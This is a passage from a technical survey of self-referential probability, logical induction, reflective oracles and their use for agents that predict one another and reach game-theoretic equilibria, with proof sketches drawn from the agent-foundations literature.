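3. **f(P) is never empty.** Finitely many sentences in R(P) restrict Pr for only finitely many φ, and a finite list of rational values satisfies them. An arithmetical formula can define a function by such a list, so these sentences are consistent with T. A contradiction would need only finitely many of them, so all of R(P) is consistent with T. Take a complete, consistent theory that contains both, and give its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0.
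4. **f(P) is convex.** If two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.
5. **The graph of f is closed.** Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then from some n on, a < Pₙ(φ) < b, so Qₙ gives a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b probability 1. In the limit, Q does too. So Q belongs to f(P).
6. **The fixed point.** By Kakutani's theorem, a map with these properties on a non-empty, compact, convex set has a point P that belongs to f(P).

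The strict inequalities matter in step 5. If P(φ) were exactly b and the condition were P(φ) ≤ b, every Pₙ(φ) could be slightly greater than b, and the argument would fail. Step 3 resembles the proof that the T-sentences are conservative, which also replaces a new symbol with a finite list.

The proof shows that there is such a P but gives no way to calculate it.

### Standard models have probability zero

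Let G be the sentence "Pr(G) < 1", where the symbol Pr stands for the system's own probabilities. G has probability 1, so it is false if we interpret Pr as the actual probability function P. Benja Fallenstein proved that this false belief has consequences for the models.

1. P(G) = 1, so Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1.
2. For every n, the sentence Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n also has probability 1, by the reflection principle.
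3. There are only countably many of these sentences, so with probability 1, a randomly chosen model satisfies all of them.
4. In such a model, Pr(⌜G⌝) is less than 1, but by less than 1/n for every ordinary number n. So the model contains an infinitely large number, and it is nonstandard.

Every set of standard models therefore has probability zero. The error concerns the agent's own probabilities, and the agent need not hold false beliefs about ordinary arithmetic. The existence proof works for any consistent T, including true arithmetic, and in that case P gives every arithmetical truth probability 1.

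Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, describes the same defect as a failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of ∃xφ(x) to be the limit of the probabilities of φ(0), φ(0) ∨ φ(1), φ(0) ∨ φ(1) ∨ φ(2) and so on. Let φ(x) be the formula Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 − 1/(x + 1). Then ∃xφ(x) has probability 1, but every finite disjunction of instances of φ(x) has probability 0.

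Line 3 of Fallenstein's proof requires countable additivity because it adds up countably many exceptions, each of probability zero. One can define a measure on the standard models that is only finitely additive and still satisfies the reflection principle. This measure also fails the Gaifman condition, so an agent that uses it still expects a counterexample to exist while ruling out each particular case.

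### The agent can't believe the principle about itself

The reflection principle is a fact about P that we state from outside, but the agent can partly believe it too. There is a P that satisfies the principle and gives probability 1 to "Pr is coherent over T". This statement goes beyond what T proves, because a coherent assignment gives T's theorems probability 1 and gives 0 = S0 probability 0, so Con(T) follows.

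The agent can't believe the reflection principle itself. Let C be the sentence "Pr is coherent over T, and for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, then Pr(⌜a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b⌝) = 1". A proof that again uses G shows that if P satisfies the reflection principle, then P(C) = 0.

1. Reason in T, and suppose both C and G. By G, Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, so there is a rational b with Pr(⌜G⌝) < b < 1.
2. By the second half of C, Pr gives probability 1 to the sentence Pr(⌜G⌝) < b.
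3. T proves that this sentence implies G. Since Pr is coherent, Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
4. So T proves C → ¬G, and therefore P(C) ≤ P(¬G).
5. But P(G) = 1, so P(C) = 0.

If C had even a small positive probability, an agent could condition on C, updating its probabilities as if it had learned C, and repeat the step to become more and more confident in its own reflection principle. But an agent cannot condition on a sentence with probability 0.

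For any particular φ, the agent can believe an approximate version. It is certain that if a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, then Pr assigns probability above 0.99 to the sentence that Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between a − 0.01 and b + 0.01. The agent need not believe the generalization to all φ.

### Procrastination with probabilities

According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic also fails on the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their successors' proofs never press a button. Suppose agents 0, 1, 2 and so on all have the probabilities P. Each agent presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let Bₙ be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button".

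1. Suppose that P(Bₙ₊₁) < 1 for some n. Since Bₙ₊₂ implies Bₙ₊₁, P(Bₙ₊₂) < 1 too.
2. By the reflection principle, Pr(⌜Bₙ₊₂⌝) < 1 has probability 1. By its program, agent n + 1 presses the button in that case, so Bₙ₊₁ has probability 1, which contradicts line 1.
3. So P(Bₙ₊₁) = 1 for every n. Every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, and none of them does.

The agents can be certain because P assigns all its probability to nonstandard models, where someone can press the button at an infinitely large time. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. If each agent presses the button unless it is at least 90% confident that a later one will, the same argument shows that every agent is at least 90% confident. This failure and the one for proofs have much the same source, a chain of trust that never ends.

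### Is it a loophole in Tarski's theorem?

Tarski's theorem still holds, because Pr is an added symbol and P is not truth. Comparing the result with type-free truth predicates is more useful, since the T-sentences for all sentences contradict each other, whereas the reflection principle for all sentences is consistent. MIRI's excerpt from the paper also compares the result with theories that leave the liar undefined. These theories have no predicate for "undefined" and no limit on how many sentences are undefined, and they leave many harmless sentences about self-reference undefined. With probabilities, every sentence has a number, and most practical claims need a probability anyway.

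Early readers of the draft asked what the principle allows anyone to infer, since it leads from a fact about P to a belief about Pr and not back. One asked whether P could satisfy it trivially by giving probability 1 to every inequality about Pr. Coherence prevents this, because Pr(⌜φ⌝) has only one value and can't be both less than ½ and greater than ½. There is also a way back:

If P(a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

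To see this, suppose P(φ) < a. Then Pr(⌜φ⌝) < a has probability 1, so a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b has probability 0. The case P(φ) > b is similar.

These replies show that the principle isn't empty, but they don't answer the main worry. The agent can use the principle to learn what it believes, but not whether its beliefs are true. An agent that learns it is 99% confident of φ has learned nothing new about φ. A truth predicate allows the step from "φ is true" to φ, and the principle provides no substitute for that step. It is therefore a loophole for describing the agent's own beliefs, but not for trusting them.

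Another reader found a problem with using Pr to make decisions. Let H′ be equivalent to Pr(⌜H′⌝) < 0.1, so that P(H′) = 0.1. Action A pays $10 if H′ is false and nothing if it is true, so it should be worth about $9. Action B pays $5. An agent compares the expected payoffs given each action. Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. Then A has probability 0, and the reflection principle guarantees only that Pr gives A a probability below 0.1, below 0.01 and so on. It doesn't limit the ratio of two such probabilities, so Pr can make H′ certain given A. A then looks worthless, and the agent chooses B, as it expected. The agent that takes $5 instead of $10 makes a similar mistake through Löb's theorem.

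### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore accepts self-referential probabilities but drops the requirement that every sentence have an exact probability. She first argues against banning self-reference. Banning it by using levels of probability, or an operator in place of a predicate, would again make it hard to generalize over someone's beliefs. Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says he doesn't have much confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark also applies to itself.

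Her semantics combines Kripke's fixed points with possible worlds. Each world has a probability distribution over worlds, which represents the agent's beliefs there. Roughly, a sentence has probability at least α at a world once the worlds where the construction has already made it true have total probability at least α. If the worlds where a coin lands heads have total probability ½, "heads" gets probability ½, and at a later stage "the probability of heads is ½" gets probability 1.

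For a sentence such as H, which is about its own probability, the construction establishes only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1. The finished language uses classical logic, but in it "the probability of H is not less than 0.7" doesn't imply "the probability of H is at least 0.7".

The usual principle of introspection, that if φ has probability at least α then it is certain that φ has probability at least α, leads to a contradiction. Campbell-Moore proposes stating it with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that φ has probability at least α, then it is certain that it does. This version is consistent, because "φ has probability at least α" need not follow from the claim that it is not true that φ has a lower probability. If the distributions over worlds are countably additive, the semantics also satisfies a suitable form of the Gaifman condition. Christiano's P needs nonstandard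 models to give H the exact value 0.7. Campbell-Moore keeps the ordinary numbers but does not give H an exact value.

### Axioms for self-referential probability

Cieśliński and colleagues start from axioms instead of models. Their theory RKf, to which they could not add introspection, combines necessitation with the usual laws of finitely additive probability for all sentences, including those with Pr. For purely mathematical sentences, which don't contain Pr, it has Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1 ↔ φ, so the agent is certain of every such sentence that is true. A stronger theory, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition.

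The two theories differ much as Christiano's P and its finitely additive relative do, though the details come from type-free truth. RKσ can interpret the Friedman–Sheard theory FS, and McGee's argument shows that it too is ω-inconsistent. RKf is conservative over its mathematical axioms and has a standard model, which can be built by the revision process used for FS. Cieśliński and colleagues therefore recommend RKf as a background theory for testing other principles about belief, and they consider the ω-inconsistency of RKσ almost as bad as a contradiction.

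Some plausible principles fail the test. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that your present beliefs should follow your expected future ones. Applied to a single moment, his principle is that, given that your probability for φ is a, φ has probability a:

If Pr(Pr(⌜φ⌝) = a) ≠ 0, then Pr(φ | Pr(⌜φ⌝) = a) = a.

Van Fraassen regarded this part as uncontroversial, but it is inconsistent with RKf. (Corner quotes around the outer sentences are left out.)

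1. Let G be equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, and suppose that "Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1" has a probability other than 0.
2. By the principle, G has probability 1 given that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1. But the two are incompatible, so G has probability 0 given that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1.
3. So "Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1" has probability 0. It is equivalent to ¬G, so Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1.
4. The theory has now proved Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, so by necessitation this sentence has probability 1, which contradicts line 3.

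The agent's theory also cannot include its own necessitation rule as a general statement. Let S be a theory that contains RKf and proves "if S proves φ, then φ has probability 1" for every φ. Since S proves ¬(0 = 1), it proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, and therefore that S does not prove 0 = 1. This last statement is Con(S), so S is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent theory S can prove the weaker claim that φ has conditional probability 1 given that S proves φ, whenever "S proves φ" has positive probability.

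### Can anyone calculate these probabilities?

An agent would have to calculate its probabilities to use them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked for probabilities that cover a language rich enough for science and that a machine could compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how hard it is to calculate probabilities even for sentences of arithmetic without Pr.

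If a coherent P over PA meets the Gaifman condition, it assigns 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one. PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, so these have probability 1. If ∃xψ(x) is a false Σ₁ sentence, PA refutes each instance, so every finite disjunction of instances has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole sentence. The result for Π₁ sentences follows by negation, and the same argument extends it to each higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines such a P, so no algorithm can compute it.

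Dropping the Gaifman condition helps, but there is still no algorithm that calculates a coherent P to arbitrary accuracy.

1. Go through the sentences in order. For each φ, look for a choice between φ and ¬φ that has positive probability together with all the earlier choices.
2. At least one of the two does, and a sufficiently accurate calculation will reveal that its probability is above 0. So the search always ends.
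3. The result is a complete, consistent extension of PA, and an algorithm has produced it. By Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem, this is impossible.

The best an algorithm can do is produce, for some coherent assignments, a series of guesses that converges to each sentence's probability. Mercier and colleagues consider this nearly useless, because the algorithm never shows how close its current guess is. They suggest dropping the requirement that the agent already know every theorem.

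### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, works with the guesses themselves. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, it treats each sentence φ as a stock whose price on day n, Pₙ(φ), serves as its probability, while a slow process reveals more and more theorems. A share in φ pays 1 if φ turns out to be true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm meets this requirement, but it is far too slow to run in practice. Its prices converge to a coherent assignment, which therefore belongs to the lowest class that Mercier and colleagues allow.

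Tarski's theorem does not prevent the agent from describing its own prices, and the agent needs no new symbol to do so. Each Pₙ is computable, so an arithmetical formula expresses "Pₙ(φ) < 0.7", and PA proves or refutes every instance by calculation.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to liar sentences. For each day n, let Hₙ be a sentence equivalent to Pₙ(⌜Hₙ⌝) < 0.7. PA eventually proves or disproves Hₙ, but usually long after day n.

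1. Suppose the price of Hₙ is above 0.71 on infinitely many of these days. Then Hₙ is false each time. A trader who sells a share whenever the price is that high collects over 71 cents on the dollar and never has to pay out.
2. Suppose the price is below 0.69 on infinitely many days. Then Hₙ is true each time, and a trader can buy for less than 69 cents a share that will pay a dollar.
3. The algorithm allows neither trader to make unlimited profits, so the price of Hₙ tends to 0.7.

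If a trader bought just below 0.7 and sold at 0.7 or above, no price would work. The rules therefore require the amount traded to vary continuously with the price, so that the algorithm can find suitable prices using a fixed-point argument, as in the existence proof for Christiano's P.

The agent's knowledge of its own probabilities is approximate in the same way. Take any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient algorithm can write out, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the probability the agent assigns to φₙ on day n. On that day, the agent assigns the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b" a probability near 1 if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside that range by a small margin, and near 0 if it is outside by a small margin. As n grows, the margin can shrink to zero and the errors vanish. But this holds only in the limit, so on any particular day the agent can be badly wrong about its own probabilities.

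The table compares what the four approaches do with "my probability for this sentence is less than 0.7".

| Approach | Probability of the sentence | Standard model? | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's P | exactly 0.7 | no | no |
| Campbell-Moore's semantics | anything from 0 to 1 | yes | no |
| RKf | the axioms don't settle it | yes | no |
| Logical induction | tends to 0.7 over time | needs no new symbol | yes, on each day |

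A logical inductor also has some trust in its later beliefs. Its probability for φ today is close to the probability it expects to assign on a chosen later day. Conditional on that later probability being above p, its probability for φ today is at least about p. This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, but uses a gradual threshold instead of an exact one to handle liar sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues get around Löb's theorem by requiring only approximate trust that becomes reliable over time.

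This trust doesn't give the agent what a truth predicate would. CT proves Con(PA), but a logical inductor that learns the theorems of PA never becomes certain of it. In the limit, the inductor assigns positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, including ¬Con(PA). It does become confident of each finite part of Con(PA). For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of 0 = S0 with fewer than f(n) symbols" tends to 1.

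## Can agents predict one another when each can consult the same predictor?

An agent that shares its world with other agents has to predict what they will do, and they may be predicting what it will do. Suppose they can all consult the same predictor, a device that takes any program and reports whether it will output 0 or 1. By the recursion theorem, someone can write a program that consults the predictor about itself and outputs the opposite, so whatever the predictor reports about that program is wrong. The argument is the liar paradox with "outputs 1" in place of "is true". More computing power doesn't help. A hypothetical halting oracle, which decides whether any ordinary program ever stops, could predict ordinary programs but not programs that consult the oracle.

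*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and have unlimited computing power. Whatever they choose, one player loses, and it would have switched if it had predicted the other's choice correctly. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

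Game theorists avoid this problem by letting players randomize. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability ½. But this theory requires a list of the players and treats them as a special kind of object, whereas real agents are ordinary parts of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues let the predictor randomize instead.

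### What a reflective oracle must answer

The machines in this theory are programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A query to O consists of a machine M, a history x (the string that M receives as input) and a rational threshold p from 0 to 1. Roughly, the question is whether M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, possibly at random, and each call uses fresh randomness. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

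- If M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, then O answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, then O answers 0.

Both probabilities are for M running with O itself. In all other cases, O may answer 1, answer 0 or choose at random with any odds. If M is certain to output 0 or 1, this happens only when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

A machine that may run forever leaves O more freedom. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts:

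| Threshold p | O's answer |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 1 |
| from 0.3 to 0.5 | unrestricted |
| above 0.5 | 0 |

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. O must have a single cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5, and answer 1 when p is below it and 0 when p is above it. O then answers as if M always halted and output 1 with probability equal to the cutoff. Anyone with access to O can find the cutoff to any accuracy by trying p = ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on.

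### The contrary machine

Let C be the machine that queries O about itself with threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that O answers 1.

1. C outputs 1 when O answers 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.
2. If q were less than ½, C would output 1 with probability greater than ½. O would then have to answer 1 every time, so q would be 1, a contradiction.
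3. If q were greater than ½, C would output 0 with probability greater than ½. O would then have to answer 0 every time, so q would be 0, which is also a contradiction.
4. So q = ½. C outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in this borderline case O may answer at random.

If C uses the threshold 0.7 instead, the same argument shows that O answers 1 with probability 0.3 and C outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The sentence "my probability is less than 0.7" also got probability 0.7 when agents assigned probabilities to sentences.

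Machines must be unable to detect borderline cases, because detecting them would lead to a contradiction. Suppose O could also report reliably whether a machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. Then a machine could ask O about itself, output 1 if the answer is yes, and toss a fair coin to choose its output if the answer is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were ½, it would always output 1, and if the probability were anything else, the coin would make it ½.

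### Why such an oracle exists

O has to answer correctly about all machines at once, including those that consult it about one another. The proof that such an O exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does the proof for Christiano's self-referential probabilities.

1. Describe a candidate by two functions. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives a value v(M) for each machine, meant to be its probability of outputting 1. A machine here includes the contents of its tapes, so each step of a computation turns one machine into another.
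2. Each candidate has a set of permitted revisions. In a revision, the oracle answers 1 if v(M) > p and 0 if v(M) < p, and its answer is unrestricted if they are equal. The new v(M) comes from looking one step ahead. It is 1 or 0 if M halts with that output, and the old value of the next machine if M takes an ordinary step. If M tosses a coin or consults the oracle, it is the average of the old values of the two possible next machines, weighted by their probabilities.
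3. The strict inequalities in step 2 again make the conditions survive limits, so Kakutani's theorem applies, and some candidate is a permitted revision of itself.
4. For this candidate, induction on the number of steps shows that v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1, and at most the probability that it does not output 0. The oracle therefore meets both conditions.

The proof doesn't provide a way to find the oracle. No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired accuracy, because a contrary machine could then compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite with certainty. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converges to each answer probability, without showing how close each guess is.

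Their algorithm lists all queries and builds a table of answers. At stage k the table covers the first k queries, and each entry is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. To test a table, the algorithm runs the machines in those queries for k steps and checks whether their outputs so far already force a different answer. If the table passes, the algorithm extends it to the next query with finer values, and if no extension passes, it backtracks. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of extensions passes every test. So the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle, although an observer can't tell whether a given stage will be revised again.

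### Why this does not contradict Tarski's theorem

Queries to O are about what machines output, not whether arbitrary sentences are true. O's answers don't always settle even whether a program halts. Suppose M runs a program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If it halts, O must answer 1 for every p below 1. If it doesn't, M never outputs anything and O may give any answer, including 1, so an answer of 1 doesn't show that the program halts.

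Leike and colleagues proved that no other method works either. If a machine could decide halting with whichever reflective oracle it was given, it could do so with a limit-computable one. It could then tell when a convergent series of guesses had settled, and so calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within ⅓. That is accurate enough for a contrary machine to make the oracle's answer wrong.

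The answer probabilities of a limit-computable oracle are also definable in arithmetic, by formulas with two alternating unbounded quantifiers. No machine using this oracle can therefore output 1 with probability greater than ½ for exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, because that would make arithmetical truth definable in arithmetic, contrary to Tarski's theorem.

Other reflective oracles do contain such information. Reflectivity does not constrain O's answers about a machine that never halts on any input, so O could answer 1 exactly when the input codes a true arithmetical sentence. Wyeth and colleagues show that any such choice of answers extends to a complete reflective oracle. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines this oracle, but its information about truth comes from the arbitrary choice of answers, not from reflectivity.

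### How two agents reach a Nash equilibrium

Consider an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it has a program W that produces the outcome of either action, with any other agents running inside W. The agent can't estimate the value of an action by running W many times, because an agent inside W might be doing the same. Instead, let E be a machine that runs W once for each action and outputs 1 with probability

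(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

The agent queries O about E with the threshold ½ and takes the action that O returns. E outputs 1 with probability greater than ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent always chooses a best action. Each agent inside W makes only one query and halts, so nothing runs forever.

Suppose action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15, and utility is the payment divided by $20. Then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so O returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. The proof-searching agent that took $5 instead of $10 was mistaken about what would follow from an action it didn't take. W supplies this information directly, but the paper assumes W and doesn't explain how an agent could obtain it.

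In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. For the first player, heads has expected utility b and tails 1 − b, so that player's machine E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − a.

1. If b > ½, O must tell the first player to choose heads, so a = 1. The second player's machine then never outputs 1, so b = 0, a contradiction.
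2. If b < ½, then a = 0. The second player's machine then always outputs 1, so b = 1, another contradiction.
3. So b = ½. If a were greater than ½, b would be 0, and if a were less than ½, b would be 1. So a = ½ as well.

The programs choose their actions without tossing coins, so all the randomness comes from O. The general theorem is that, for any number of players, such agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if O satisfies the reflective conditions for their queries.

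Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of the road and want to choose the same side. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or each chooses either side with probability ½, so that they crash half the time. A different oracle produces each equilibrium, and neither the drivers' programs nor the reflective conditions determine which one occurs.

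### The grain of truth problem

These agents know one another's programs, but players usually have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose what seems best. They said that a player's initial beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. If every player's beliefs meet this condition, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

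The condition is hard to meet because each player needs a class of strategies to have beliefs about, and the class must also contain the player's best strategy given those beliefs, since the opponents reason in the same way. Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. For each time t, the class contains the strategy "cooperate until time t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". It also contains the strategy "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever". A player with beliefs about this class always has a best strategy in it. If "do whatever the other player did last" is added, the best strategy may fall outside the class. Adding that best strategy as well changes everyone's beliefs, which changes their best strategies again.

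The class of all computable strategies doesn't work either, because the best strategy against a mixture of them is generally not computable. Leike and colleagues proposed the class of all strategies that a machine can compute with a fixed reflective oracle O:

1. Ordinary programs that always halt can't be listed by an algorithm. With O this doesn't matter, because O fills in the missing probabilities of machines that don't halt. Every machine then yields a strategy, and an algorithm can list the machines.
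2. A machine with access to O can compute a belief that gives positive probability to every strategy on the list.
3. A machine with access to O can also follow a best strategy given such beliefs, by comparing the values of two actions at the threshold ½, as the agents in matching pennies do.

The class therefore contains every computable strategy and a best strategy for players who have beliefs about the class. If O is limit computable, these strategies are too.

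Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper suggested, but did not prove, that this meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They prove it for repeated games with computable rewards in which players know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time.

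### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always chooses heads. The second player wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first. But each player believes that if it departs from its own pattern, it will probably never win again. Neither sees anything that contradicts this belief, so both keep to their patterns.

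The remedy is Thompson sampling. From time to time, a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while. This gives it varied enough experience to learn. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game with several players, in the sense that for any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best reply to the others tends to 1. The players may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise.

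### Earlier impossibility results and the shared oracle

Some economists had concluded that no rich class of strategies could work. John Nachbar proved that several natural requirements on a class conflict. One of them, purity, requires that for every randomized strategy, the class contain a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomized strategy takes with more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class fails this requirement because of a relative of the contrary machine. At step t, this strategy queries O about the t-th machine on the list and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

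Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued differently that rational players randomize only when two actions are worth exactly the same, and that such ties almost never happen after a small random real number is added to each payoff. In matching pennies with these payoffs, the players either fail to predict each other or don't act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class allows only countably many games, so arbitrary real numbers can't occur as payoffs. They add that O's freedom over machines that don't halt influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the result depend on ties that the oracle creates.

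All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose one driver's oracle favours left and the other's favours right. When either driver consults its oracle about the other, the answer is about a driver who uses that same oracle, so both are confident and they crash. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

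### Agents that predict themselves

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, agents like those in matching pennies always defect, even against an exact copy, because each holds the other's choice fixed when comparing its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent is uncertain about its own future actions and learns about them from experience. If it has learned that a similar agent tends to act as it does, it can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, and can therefore choose to cooperate.

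These agents need a grain of truth about whole universes that contain them. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide it, and they also construct an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one predictor, which averages over all machines that can consult that same oracle. The average leaves out the probability that a machine never halts, whereas a reflective oracle assigns it arbitrarily to 0 or 1. However, the alternative requires all agents to have the same initial beliefs, and each agent can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

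The paper's main theorem about behaviour is that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about what happens. The beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so the equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the data

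Solomonoff induction, introduced by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is an ideal method for predicting a sequence of bits. It averages over hypotheses that programs can express and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The resulting predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it averages over. This remains true if the programs can use a deterministic oracle, because the predictor then needs a stronger oracle. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a predictor, ξ, that averages over all hypotheses computable by machines with a fixed reflective oracle and is itself one of those hypotheses.

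The benefit appears when a rule covers only some of the bits. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this if someone uses its own predictions to choose the odd bits. Kusum proves that ξ always learns it:

1. Let ν be the hypothesis that each even bit is certain to repeat its predecessor and that each odd bit has the probability ξ gives it. A machine with the oracle can compute ξ's predictions, so ν is among the hypotheses, with some weight w > 0.
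2. ξ therefore gives every finite string at least w times the probability that ν gives it.
3. On a sequence that obeys the rule, ξ and ν give the odd bits the same probabilities, and ν gives each even bit probability 1. So the product of ξ's probabilities for the even bits never falls below w.
4. This is possible only if those probabilities tend to 1. If w is 1/1000, for example, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most nine times, because ten halvings give 1/1024.

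The general theorem covers rules that only limit the probability of the next bit to a computable range, which may depend on the bits so far. If the process generating the bits obeys the rule, then with probability 1 the distance between ξ's predictions and the permitted range tends to zero. The expected sum of the squared distances is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C does not depend on the rule.

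ξ's predictions are also calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if ξ keeps giving probabilities near 0.7, then about 70% of those bits turn out to be 1. As with logical induction, this requires gradual thresholds, so predictions near the edge of the chosen range count for less.

Kusum also constructs an equally good predictor that differs from ξ in at most one prediction along any sequence. Its predictions contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class, but it is still open whether ξ's predictions do too. The class and both predictors depend on the chosen oracle. Even with a limit-computable oracle, an algorithm can approximate the predictors' outputs but cannot determine how large its errors are.
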